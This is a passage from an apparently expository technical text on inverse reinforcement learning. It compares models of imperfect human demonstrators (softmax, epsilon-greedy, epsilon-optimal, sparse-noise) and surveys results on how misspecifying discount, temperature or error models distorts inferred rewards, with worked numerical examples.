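A person who puts a mug on a coaster decides on a plan, perhaps to set the mug straight down or to pull the coaster closer first, and then has to carry it out with her hands. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, gave each stage its own Boltzmann distribution. Once she has chosen a plan $p$, the probability of a movement $\tau$ falls exponentially with its cost $C(\tau)$, with a coefficient $\beta_{\text{traj}}$. The cost might be the length of the movement or the effort it takes. The plan itself has a cost that summarises all the ways of executing it:

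$$F(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{traj}}} \ln\, \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\beta_{\text{traj}} C(\tau)}\, \mathbf{1}(\tau \text{ succeeds})\Big], \qquad P(p) \propto e^{-\beta_{\text{plan}} F(p)}$$

The average is over the movements that a planning program proposes for that plan, and failed movements contribute zero. Zandonati and colleagues call $F$ the free energy, after the physics quantity with the same form.

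Suppose that every way of carrying out plan A succeeds at a cost of 1, while plan B succeeds in one attempt out of ten, at a cost of 0.5. With $\beta_{\text{traj}} = 2$, the free energy of A is 1 and that of B is 1.65. With $\beta_{\text{plan}} = 2$ as well, she chooses A 79% of the time. If each plan were scored by its lowest-cost movement instead, she would choose B 73% of the time. Scoring by free energy therefore favours plans that are hard to get wrong, a little like the self-aware demonstrator who avoids "narrow" because she expects to slip there.

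When the two coefficients are equal, the stages merge into a single exponential over all movements, weighted by how often the planner proposes them. When they differ, the model can describe people whom a single coefficient cannot, such as someone with good judgement and shaky hands (high $\beta_{\text{plan}}$, low $\beta_{\text{traj}}$) or a dexterous person with poor strategies (the reverse). The nested logit has the same structure, but it cannot describe the person with shaky hands, because its noise model requires the coefficient within a group to be at least as large as the one between groups.

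Because $F$ uses an average, a plan gains from having a larger share of proposed movements that are low-cost and successful. With a soft value, it would also gain simply from having more movements that carry it out. The share depends on how the planner proposes movements, which may differ from how the demonstrator chooses them.

Zandonati and colleagues use the model to teach a robot a task from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes short programs that describe possible goals and constraints. The system scores each program by how rational the demonstration would have been if the program described the person's aim. It also generates plans the person did not follow, because a detour suggests a hidden subgoal only if a more direct plan was available. The score is an approximation from a finite sample because no computer can list every plan or movement.

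With one demonstration, the robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems that planned with a vision-language model but did not score rationality. With three demonstrations, it was 28 points higher. Those systems lack the likelihood, so the gain is evidence that checking explanations against a planner helps. The comparison doesn't show whether two coefficients describe people better than one.

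## Epsilon-optimal demonstrators and occasional large errors

Under every likelihood so far, the more reward an error loses, the less often the demonstrator tends to make it. Some errors do not follow this pattern. For example, a driver who knows her route may miss her exit because a passenger asks her a question. Two other models of the demonstrator allow such errors, and they are easy to confuse because both use the symbol ε.

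An epsilon-greedy demonstrator acts at random with probability ε at each step and otherwise takes an optimal action. An epsilon-optimal demonstrator may follow any policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best achievable. Here ε is an amount of reward, and it limits her total expected loss but not how that loss is spread across steps.

### The epsilon-greedy likelihood

Let $A^*_R(s)$ be the set of actions with the highest $Q^*$ in state $s$ under the reward $R$. If the demonstrator breaks ties at random and a slip can land on any action, the likelihood is

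$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \left[ (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[a \in A^*_R(s)]}{|A^*_R(s)|} + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|} \right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the recorded action is optimal and 0 otherwise. A slip can still pick the best action by chance, so with three actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the demonstrator errs on 6.7% of steps.

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form of likelihood, giving each optimal action in a state one probability and every other action a lower one. The demonstrator is perfect if the lower probability is zero and acts at random if the two are equal. Melo and Lopes chose this likelihood partly because it made their algorithm easier to analyse. The algorithm picks the states in which to ask an expert for the right action, and they proved a bound on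 how many questions it needs.

The reward affects this likelihood only through the list of best actions in each state. Two rewards with the same lists have the same likelihood for any demonstrations, so Melo and Lopes keep one of them and give it the prior probability of both. Even unlimited data therefore leave the same ambiguity about the reward as a perfect demonstrator would. The demonstrator's error rate measures ε but not the action gaps. This likelihood does remove the trade-off between $\beta$ and the scale of the reward, because multiplying a reward by ten does not change which actions are best.

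When no actions tie, the most likely reward is the one under which the fewest recorded actions were mistakes. As the reward changes, the likelihood stays constant until a different action becomes best, then jumps. Its gradient is zero between jumps, so it would not guide a sampler that follows gradients, such as the ValueWalk method of Bajgar and colleagues.

### Cheap errors and ruinous ones

Suppose that a state has three actions with optimal Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0.

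| Action worth | Softmax, $\beta = 1$ | Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.933 |
| 9.9 | 0.475 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 0.00002 | 0.033 |

Suppose a demonstrator chooses among three actions, and the second-best and worst actions have Q-values 0.1 and 10 below the best. With an inverse temperature of 1, a softmax demonstrator takes the second-best action almost half the time and the worst about once in 42,000 choices. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator takes these two actions equally often, although the worst loses a hundred times as much value as the second-best.

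The two models lead to very different conclusions when an observer compares this reward with one that is zero everywhere, under which each action has probability 1/3.

| What the demonstrator does | Odds under the softmax | Odds under epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action worth 0 once | 14,000 : 1 against the true reward | 10 : 1 against |
| Takes the action worth 10 once | 1.6 : 1 for | 2.8 : 1 for |
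| Takes the actions worth 10 and 9.9 five times each | 57 : 1 for | 580 : 1 against |

After one large error, the softmax observer needs to see the best action about 21 times to return to even odds, while the epsilon-greedy observer is past even odds after seeing it three times. The size of the loss does not affect the epsilon-greedy observer, who would reach the same odds of 10 to 1 if the worst action had lost 10,000.

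The last row shows the drawback of the epsilon-greedy model. A person who can't tell 10 from 9.9 is behaving sensibly, but the model treats half of her choices as slips, which makes it probable under the model that she wants nothing at all.

An observer could keep the softmax and allow for large errors by lowering $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.27$, the worst action has a probability of about 3.3%, and the other two remain nearly equally likely. But the same $\beta$ applies in every other state. In a state with two actions where the wrong one loses 3, the predicted error rate rises from 5% to 31%. A single $\beta$ therefore cannot describe a demonstrator who is careful to avoid moderate losses but occasionally makes a very large error.

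Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is not exploring. This excludes, for example, an agent with an epsilon-greedy policy, which sometimes acts at random on purpose in order to learn. A pianist who plays a wrong note is trying to maximise her reward, so the assumption does not exclude her, but the Boltzmann likelihood gives her worst mistakes almost no probability.

The epsilon-greedy likelihood also depends on how the demonstrator expects to act in the future. Suppose a walker can step in four directions and slips on 10% of her steps, moving in a uniformly random direction. On a path along a cliff edge, she has a 2.5% chance of going over the edge at each step, and a 22% chance over ten steps. If she knows this, she'll take the path further inland. An observer who computes the best actions from $Q^*$, as if she never slipped, will attribute every inland step to a slip or a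 liking for the inland path.

### A limit on loss is not a likelihood

In the three-action state, a demonstrator who takes the second action with probability $p_2$ and the third with probability $p_3$ loses $0.1\,p_2 + 10\,p_3$ on average. The softmax demonstrator errs in 47.5% of her choices and loses 0.05, while the epsilon-greedy demonstrator errs in only 6.7% of hers but loses 0.34. Because the second action loses only 0.1, a demonstrator can be close to optimal in value while rarely taking the optimal action.

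Many different policies are epsilon-optimal with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. One always takes the action worth 9.9, and another takes the best action 99% of the time and the ruinous one 1% of the time. If an observer knows a demonstrator's whole policy, the definition rules out the candidate rewards under which that policy loses more than 0.1, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining rewards to another.

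An observer who sees only a few recorded actions, not the whole policy, cannot even do that much. Under the true reward, the limit on loss only restricts the probability of the ruinous action to between 0 and 1%, but a likelihood needs a single probability for each action.

To get a likelihood, the observer must also assume a distribution over the policies within the limit. If all the policies that lose at most 0.1 are equally probable, the average probabilities of the three actions are 66.3%, 33.3% and 0.33%. But if the observer believes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, only two policies qualify, and weighting them equally gives 50%, 50% and 0. The same limit can therefore make a single ruinous action either unlikely or impossible, depending on the distribution.

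The actions are also no longer independent given the reward. Under the first distribution, seeing the demonstrator take the second action once raises the probability that she takes it next time from 33% to 50%, because she keeps the same policy, like a person with a lasting habit.

### Priors over policies

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis score a reward by averaging over policies, and in their model such a distribution would be the policy prior $p(\pi \mid R)$. They mention in a footnote that this prior could describe how close to optimal the demonstrator is, but their method uses a softmax with an unknown coefficient.

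They tested the method on a hundred random decision processes and a hundred random mazes in which actions failed 30% of the time. They computed the best policy for each inferred reward and compared it with the demonstrator's own policy under her true reward. The inferred policy lost less reward than hers, even when she was nearly optimal. This is possible because an observer who learns what she was aiming for does not have to copy her errors. Ng and Russell's method, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler and a game-theoretic method did not improve on her policy on average. However, every demonstrator followed a softmax policy, so the experiment favours the model that assumes one and doesn't test it on other kinds of error.

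*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, by the same two researchers, calls the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify" as a prior on policies and proposes an alternative that reverses the usual direction of inference. The observer first infers the demonstrator's policy without considering rewards, then determines which rewards would make that policy nearly optimal.

The observer updates a prior over policies on the demonstrations and samples a set of policies from the posterior. For each sampled policy and candidate reward, the observer computes how much value the policy loses relative to the best policy for that reward. The observer also chooses a prior over ε, such as an exponential one, that makes small losses more probable than large ones. For a given policy and ε, the candidate rewards under which the policy loses at most ε share the probability in proportion to their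 prior weights, and all others get none. Averaging over ε and the sampled policies gives the posterior over rewards. The average over ε is easy to compute because the set of rewards with nonzero probability changes only when ε passes one of the computed losses.

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the second action, ε has an exponential prior with mean 1, and the observer considers three equally weighted rewards.

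| Q-values under the reward | Loss from always taking the second action | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 55% |
| 10, 9.9, 0 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 0, 0, 10 | 10 | below 0.01% |

The prior probability that ε is below 0.1 is 9.5%, and in that case only the zero reward remains possible. The probability that ε lies between 0.1 and 10 is 90.5%, split equally between the first two rewards. The probability that ε exceeds 10 is negligible.

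This posterior differs from one based on a likelihood in two ways. First, the demonstrations never change the observer's beliefs about how good the demonstrator is, because the prior over ε is independent of the policy and the data are informative only about the policy. Second, the demonstrations never count against the zero reward. If the demonstrator always took the best action, the zero reward and the true reward would each have 50% probability, however long the observer watched. Under the epsilon-greedy likelihood, ten such choices favour the true reward by about 30,000 to 1, because a demonstrator with zero reward would be unlikely to repeat one action ten times.

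The multitask paper's experiments used rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1 across states. This constraint excludes the zero reward but not rewards that are nearly equal everywhere, under which almost any policy is close to optimal. The prior over rewards therefore matters more in this model than in the usual one.

One experiment used a five-state chain and a demonstrator who was still learning the task and exploring by an epsilon-greedy rule, the kind of agent that Ramachandran and Amir had excluded. With long demonstrations, the model based on near-optimality was much more computationally efficient than simple sampling from a softmax prior, because it samples policies that already fit the data. Most rewards and coefficients drawn from a prior fit a long demonstration poorly. The efficiency gain doesn't show that near-optimality describes people better than the softmax.

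### Demonstrators with a known limit on their loss

Another group of methods identifies only which rewards are possible, without using distributions over policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the observer knows the policies of one optimal expert and several weaker ones and, for each weaker expert, a limit $\xi$ on how much less value she gets than the optimal expert from any state. The paper's example is a racing team with professionals, test drivers and beginners.

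An optimal expert who always takes the first of three actions does not reveal how much worse the other two are. If a second demonstrator always takes the second action and loses at most 0.1 by doing so, the gap between the first two actions is between 0 and 0.1. We can infer almost the same thing from the softmax likelihood when one person splits her choices between two actions, but this bound requires no assumption about why the second demonstrator errs.

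A demonstrator gives less information about an action she rarely takes. If she loses at most $\xi$ overall on a single decision, an action she takes with probability $p$ can be worse than the best one by at most $\xi/p$. For example, if she takes an action 1% of the time and loses at most 0.1 overall, that action can be worse than the best one by as much as 10, because it may account for all of her loss. In longer tasks, the bound divides $\xi$ by $p$ times the discounted number of visits to the state. Weak demonstrators are most informative when they often act differently from the expert and still lose little, and one who behaves exactly like the expert adds no information to the expert's demonstrations.

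Poiani and colleagues also showed that estimating the possible rewards takes at least as much data with the extra experts as with one. In the worst case, it takes much more when the weaker experts spread their choices over many actions, because estimating the frequency of a rare action requires many recordings. They proved that sampling every state and action equally often is as efficient as any method can be, up to constant and logarithmic factors, when the weaker experts are close enough to optimal. Their work is theoretical, and they left practical algorithms to later research.

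*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* assumes a declared limit ε on each demonstrator's loss relative to an optimal policy, and keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within her limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set of rewards but never enlarge it. A policy's value is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the discounted frequency with which the policy takes that action in that state, so it is linear in the reward. Each limit can therefore be written as a set of linear inequalities, which standard software handles easily.

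The test was a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals, each carrying a walker from its entrance to another cell. In one version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked as if the others did not exist, so none of them was close to optimal. The score was the loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, where 0 is perfect. The baseline was a maximum-entropy model that combined all the demonstrations in one likelihood.

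| Demonstrators | Limits on loss | Maximum-entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, who each know a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The baseline hardly improves because maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrators did most often, and at most entrances nineteen of the twenty walked past. By contrast, the limits exclude any reward under which portal 7 is a waste of time, however many demonstrators ignore the portal, because the one who uses it would lose too much.

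In another test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use only one tool and wrote dummy calls for the others. The method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The baseline averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

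Part of the method's advantage may come from its rule for choosing among the rewards that satisfy every limit. It needs such a rule because a reward that is equal everywhere always satisfies them. In the grid, the rule picks the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a policy known or assumed to be much worse, and the baseline doesn't use that information. The baseline in the grid also had a coefficient of 1 for every demonstrator, and a different value might have suited the scale of the rewards better.

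The larger difficulty is knowing the limits. Suppose someone sets a limit of 0.05 for the demonstrator who always takes the action worth 9.9. She loses 0.1, so the method discards the true reward, and since the set of possible rewards can only shrink, no later demonstration restores it. Assuming a perfect demonstrator causes the same problem, with slightly less tolerance for error. The paper suggests tuning unknown limits by starting with generous values and lowering them while checking the results on validation data. Under the multitask model's exponential prior over ε, a loss slightly above the expected size makes a reward less probable without excluding it.

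### A reliability for every action

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, kept the softmax but no longer used a single $\beta$ for all actions. Their motivating example was taxi drivers, most of whom take passengers to their destinations efficiently, while a few are new to the city or make a detour to raise the fare. Zheng and colleagues call this sparse noise, meaning that most behaviour is nearly optimal and a small part is badly wrong.

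Each recorded action gets its own coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which the observer does not know and has to infer. An action with $\alpha = 1$ follows the ordinary softmax, and one with $\alpha$ near 0 is almost random and says almost nothing about the reward. Zheng and colleagues wanted a prior that puts many actions near 1 and still allows a few near 0. They found no convenient distribution of that kind on the interval, so they set

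$$\alpha = e^{-\gamma^2}, \qquad p(\gamma) = \frac{k}{2}\,e^{-k|\gamma|}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a hidden variable for each action, not the discount factor. Its prior is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, corresponding to reliable actions, and long tails, corresponding to wild ones. The constant $k$ sets how quickly the tails fall.

Zheng and colleagues used $k = 1.5$, which gives about 10% of actions a reliability below 0.1. They compared this prior with a bell curve of the same height at zero, under which only about 0.4% of actions are that unreliable. An observer with the bell curve needs much stronger evidence before treating an action as noise, so a bad trip has more influence on the inferred reward.

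In the state with actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the model gives probabilities of about 50%, 47% and 3.6% when we average the softmax over this prior and leave out a further setting that weakens the prior's influence. The two good actions are almost as close in probability as under the softmax with $\beta = 1$, and the ruinous action is about as probable as under the epsilon-greedy model. After seeing the ruinous action, an observer who believes this reward is correct lowers the expected reliability of that action from 0.67 to about 0.06 and largely ignores it.

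The epsilon-greedy demonstrator is itself a mixture of this kind. On a share $1-\varepsilon$ of her steps her coefficient is infinite, and on the rest it is 0. Mixing a softmax with random choice,

$$P(a \mid s, R) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}$$

gives 51%, 46% and 3.3% in the example, with $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It needs no hidden variable and is nearly as simple to compute as the softmax. The Laplace model has the advantage that it also covers actions of middling reliability.

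Zheng and colleagues find the reward by alternating two steps until it settles. First, they hold the current reward fixed and estimate how reliable each action is. Then they hold the reliabilities fixed and run Ramachandran and Amir's sampler with each action weighted by its reliability. This procedure may reinforce early mistakes, because an action that contradicts the current reward loses weight and so does less to correct it.

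They first tested the method on grid worlds with random costs, where artificial agents tried to reach an exit. Each trajectory had one reliability $\alpha$ instead of one for each action. It was around 0.9 in 90% of the trajectories and around 0.1 in the rest. The model with the Laplace prior beat both the version with the bell curve and the original 2007 method. It inferred rewards closer to the true ones, ranked the actions in each state more accurately, and was better at identifying the unreliable trajectories. However, the agents followed the assumed softmax and all pursued the same reward, so the tests did not cover a case like the dishonest driver.

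The taxi data come closer to a demonstrator who makes occasional large errors. Zheng and colleagues used more than 3,000 trips through a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. About 10% of the training trips were by taxis without a passenger or were hand-labelled detours. They tested each model only on trips with passengers. Under the Laplace model, the negative log-likelihood of the test trips clustered around 0.04, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 96% for a typical action. The other two methods did clearly worse. The Laplace model was also the best at identifying the empty taxis in training data from four different days. Its accuracy fell when $k$ was too large, because the prior then allows for fewer abnormal trips.

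The driver of an empty taxi is looking for a passenger, which is a different goal with its own reward rather than a mistake. A low $\alpha$ treats her route as noise. This does no harm here, because the researchers wanted to learn the route preferences of drivers with passengers, but it would if the rare behaviour mattered. For example, a driver who avoids a school at closing time on one trip in ten may look just as anomalous, and the method would then discard the only evidence that she cares about the children.

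## What happens to the inferred reward when people err differently

If an observer gives a 90% interval for every reward, about 90% of the true rewards should fall inside. Bayes' rule guarantees this on average, provided the true rewards come from the observer's prior and the demonstrators choose as the likelihood assumes. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. They drew each cell's reward from a Gaussian and simulated a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ giving five demonstrations of five steps per grid. They then used ValueWalk to draw 5,000 rewards from each posterior, as a near-exact reference for two faster approximations.

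| Method | True cell rewards inside the 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Return of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | 75 |
| Q-based variational method | 90.1% | 91.3% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | -22 |

A return of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the best policy for the true reward. AVRIL, an earlier variational method by Chan and van der Schaar, keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the Q-values. Its intervals miss almost half the true rewards even though its likelihood is correct, so approximation alone can make an observer overconfident.

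The test is easier to pass than it looks, because an observer who starts with the right prior gets the right coverage for cells far from the recorded path without learning anything about them. A record of 25 steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the posterior for cells far from the path stays close to the prior.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions whose values differ by 1, and the observer assumes $\beta = 2$. The model predicts that she picks the better action 88% of the time. But she is distracted a third of the time and then picks at random, so she picks the better action only 75% of the time. The observer therefore infers that the values differ by only $\ln 3 / 2 \approx 0.55$.

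With a flat prior and 100 recorded choices, the 90% interval for the gap runs from 0.36 to 0.74. With 10,000 choices it runs from 0.53 to 0.57. Both intervals exclude the true gap of 1, and the longer record only makes the observer more certain of the wrong value. The observer still knows which action is better, so a machine that acts on the inferred reward would choose correctly here. Most research on wrong demonstrator models examines how far this result extends to other cases.

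### The demonstrators of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir ran the earliest test with demonstrators who don't follow the softmax. One of their simulated demonstrators had not finished learning, and the other planned over a short horizon. The prior was also wrong, because they drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution but gave the sampler a flat prior.

Their method still beat Ng and Russell's algorithm, but the comparison had no Boltzmann-rational demonstrator as a control, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss came from the wrong model and how much from too little data. A short-horizon planner with a fixed rule makes the same error every time it returns to a state, and the likelihood counts each repeat as new evidence. Longer records than theirs might have exposed this problem.

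A smaller check in the same paper came closer to testing the posterior. For a process with 16 states, Ramachandran and Amir collected the randomly generated rewards under which the expert produced the same trajectory, and compared them with rewards from their sampler. They needed no formula for the expert's errors to collect the first set, because they could run the expert on each reward. They judged the two sets to be very close, but their evidence is a pair of scatter plots for two states of one process, with no measure of agreement.

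### Mistakes about the demonstrator that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022) gave a general answer in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They supposed that the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly under the assumed model. They then asked when this reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one, and when it must meet the stricter standard of ranking all policies in the same order.

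For the Boltzmann-rational model, the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one if the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and takes her best actions most often. The reason is short. The observer fits Q-values that satisfy

$$\beta\, Q_{\text{inferred}}(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \text{a constant for each state}$$

so the most frequent action always gets the highest inferred value. If the most frequent action is also the best one under the true reward, both rewards recommend it in every state.

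Even when the observer correctly identifies the best action, the inferred values of the other actions can be badly wrong. In the state with actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0, an epsilon-greedy demonstrator might take them with probabilities 93.3%, 3.3% and 3.3%. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ infers that the second and third actions are both worth 3.3 less than the first. If the best action later becomes unavailable, the observer has no preference between the remaining two, although one is worth 9.9 and the other 0.

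Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong about $\beta$ by any amount and still recover the ranking of all policies, even if the demonstrator's true $\beta$ changes from one reward to another. The observer cannot be wrong about any other part of the model.

| How the demonstrator really chooses | What a Boltzmann-rational observer is sure to recover |
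|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational with another $\beta$ | The ranking of all policies |
| Any rule that takes the best actions most often and the others sometimes | The optimal policies |
| Softmax over values that foresee her own errors | Neither |
| Softmax over soft values | Neither |
| Boltzmann-rational with another discount factor | Neither |

The tree with "safe" and "narrow" shows why the guarantee fails when a demonstrator anticipates her own mistakes. With a prize of 10 behind "narrow", the optimal first choice is "narrow", but a demonstrator who knows she may slip picks "safe" 51% of the time, so the observer infers a reward that makes "safe" optimal. Soft values have a similar effect. At $\beta = 0.2$, three worthless buttons behind a door have a soft value of about 5.5, so a demonstrator who plans with soft values chooses that door over a sure reward of 3 about 62% of the time.

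The perfect-demonstrator model allows no error. The commuter always passes the pillar on the left, although both sides are equally short. If the observer assumes that a perfect demonstrator uses all her best actions, the observer will infer from this habit that the left side is strictly better. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the observer draws the same conclusion if she goes left more often than right, but a machine that then goes left still takes a shortest route. Skalse and Abate count this as a failure because they require exactly the same optimal policies, and they suggested measuring the distance between rewards instead.

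The favorable result also requires that the assumed model can produce the demonstrator's policy under some reward. It always can when the reward may depend on both state and action and she takes every action with positive probability in every state. When the reward depends only on the cell, no reward reproduces the policy of the walker who slips left on 5% of her steps everywhere, and the inferred reward depends on how the algorithm handles demonstrations it cannot fit.

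### A wrong discount factor

A person at a fork can reach a prize of 1 after one step or a prize of 2.5 after four. She discounts by 0.7 per step, so the near prize is worth 0.70 to her and the far one $0.7^4 \times 2.5 \approx 0.60$. She takes the near prize more than half the time.

The observer assumes a discount of 0.9. To match her behaviour, the near prize must still be worth 0.10 more than the far one, which requires a far prize of

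$$\frac{0.9 - 0.10}{0.9^4} \approx 1.22$$

The inferred reward for the far prize is about half its true size. The value of $\beta$ does not affect this result because it multiplies the gap between the prizes' values on both sides of the equation and cancels. A machine that uses the inferred reward to plan for her with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the near prize. With the true reward, it would take the far prize, which is worth 1.64 compared with 0.90 for the near one.

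Moving the far prize closer can help the observer notice the mistake. When it is two steps away, she values it at 1.23 and mostly takes it, and the observer infers a prize of 1.76. The prize has not changed, so an observer who infers 1.22 at one distance and 1.76 at another has reason to doubt the model.

Skalse and Abate showed that the problem affects nearly every model of the demonstrator, and that a wrong transition function also causes it. Their proof applies to any model in which reward changes that never alter the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, don't affect the demonstrator's behaviour. They found the result for the discount factor surprising because researchers usually choose it somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a small error to have little effect, but left the question open.

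*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) showed that a very wide class of demonstrator models cannot guarantee a sound inference under even arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor, the transition probabilities or the observed policy.

In the corridor, an error of 0.01 in the discount can change which way a planner goes. The usual reward is 1 per time step in cell 5. Potential shaping at a discount of 0.90, with $\Phi = 100$ in cell 1 and zero elsewhere, adds 90 when the walker steps into cell 1, and subtracts 10 for each step she stays there and 100 when she leaves. At 0.90 these amounts cancel, so she behaves as before. At 0.89 the later losses count for slightly less, and being in cell 1 becomes worth about 1.12 per time step, more than the 1 she gets in cell 5. From cell 3, a planner with a discount of 0.89 therefore goes left with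 the shaped reward, though it goes right with the original.

No walk recorded at a discount of 0.90 can show which of the two rewards the walker has, so an observer who assumes 0.89 cannot guarantee even the right direction. However, the example needs rewards about a hundred times larger than the one in cell 5, and a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 makes them practically impossible. Restricting the reward to depend only on the cell rules them out. Skalse and Abate noted that such restrictions can make the inference reliable. For instance, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, the discount no longer affects which policy is best.

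### A wrong temperature

Errors in $\beta$ are the mildest case, and a result from 2026 puts a number on their effect for demonstrators with soft values. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner who chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. Their expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, and the learner assumes a coefficient $\eta$ that plays the role of $\beta$. Since the coefficient trades off against the scale of the reward, an expert whose real coefficient is $\eta^E$ behaves as if her reward were $\eta^E/\eta$ times as large. The loss from this is at most

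$$\Big(\frac{\eta^E}{\eta} - 1\Big)^2 \times \text{a constant}$$

where the constant depends on the reward and on how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to it in the environments concerned. The loss therefore grows with the square of the mismatch.

Suppose two actions differ in reward by 1 and the learner assumes a coefficient of 1. If the expert's coefficient is 1.25, the learner infers a gap of 1.25, and its soft-optimal policy loses 0.006 of the combined value of reward and entropy. If the expert's coefficient is 1.5, the loss is 0.021, nearly four times as much for twice the mismatch. The loss arises only because the learner deliberately randomizes and misjudges how much to do so. A learner that takes the action with the highest inferred value loses nothing.

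Villin and colleagues proved a more general version for any expert whose behaviour in every environment matches a single reward close to the true one. The learned reward then transfers to other environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour, and no number of demonstrations removes the remaining error. A wrong temperature meets this condition if the mismatch is small enough, but myopia does not, because the person at the fork acts as if the far prize were worth 1.22 in one environment and 1.76 in the other.

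### How much reward error a given model error causes

Unlike the all-or-nothing guarantees so far, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a slightly better model of people gives a slightly better inferred reward. The paper describes the reward by parameters $\theta$ and studies an observer who estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, without a prior. It measures the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$.

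When actions are continuous, a small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward, yet the squared error of the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

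Their appendix gives an example of the construction. A person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so she prefers numbers near 0 when $\theta$ is near 0 and numbers near 1 when $\theta$ is near 1. The observer assumes she chooses by a softmax. She does, except that when $\theta$ is below 0.001 she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in one interval, which is close to 1 and a trillionth wide. She still lands in it less than once in a thousand choices, so her policy barely differs from the model, with a divergence of about 0.01. But if the only recorded choice is in the interval, the observer infers that $\theta$ is near 1 when it is actually near 0.

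Hong and colleagues considered such a case unlikely in practice, because the quirk must occur exactly at the recorded actions. The data are also "likely" only in the sense that the recorded action has the highest probability density. Actions very close to it do not, and the person rarely picks any action in the interval.

Similar disagreements exist about Bayesian inference in general. As Hong and colleagues recount, Owhadi and others showed in 2015 that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Sprungk showed in 2020 that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

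The good news required an assumption about the shape of the likelihood. For each state and action, the log-probability of the action must be strongly concave in $\theta$, which means that it curves downward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c > 0$. Then the expected squared error of the reward obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

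The right side of the bound averages only over the states that the person visits under the true reward. Improving the model in those states therefore lowers the bound. The bound applies to the *squared* error, so the error itself may shrink more slowly than the word "linear" suggests. With $c = 1$, reducing the divergence a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, lowers the limit on the error only tenfold, from 0.14 to 0.014.

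The concavity assumption means, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it cannot become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found this natural but gave a simple navigation problem that violates it. The likelihood over $Q^*$ isn't guaranteed to satisfy it either. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the data determine the reward uniquely, which rules out the shaped rewards that make a wrong discount so dangerous in the corridor. This assumption explains most of why their conclusions are optimistic while those of Skalse and Abate, who consider every possible reward function rather than a few unknown parameters, are pessimistic.

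Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence itself for two biases. If a person discounts by $\gamma^*$ and the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

$$\frac{2|A|\,R_{max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

The formula gives about 7.3 for four actions, rewards up to 1, and discounts of 0.90 and 0.89. The divergence between a person who always takes the same action and one who picks at random among four is only 1.39, so the formula is of little use in realistic cases except to show that the error disappears as the two discounts converge.

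### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten players

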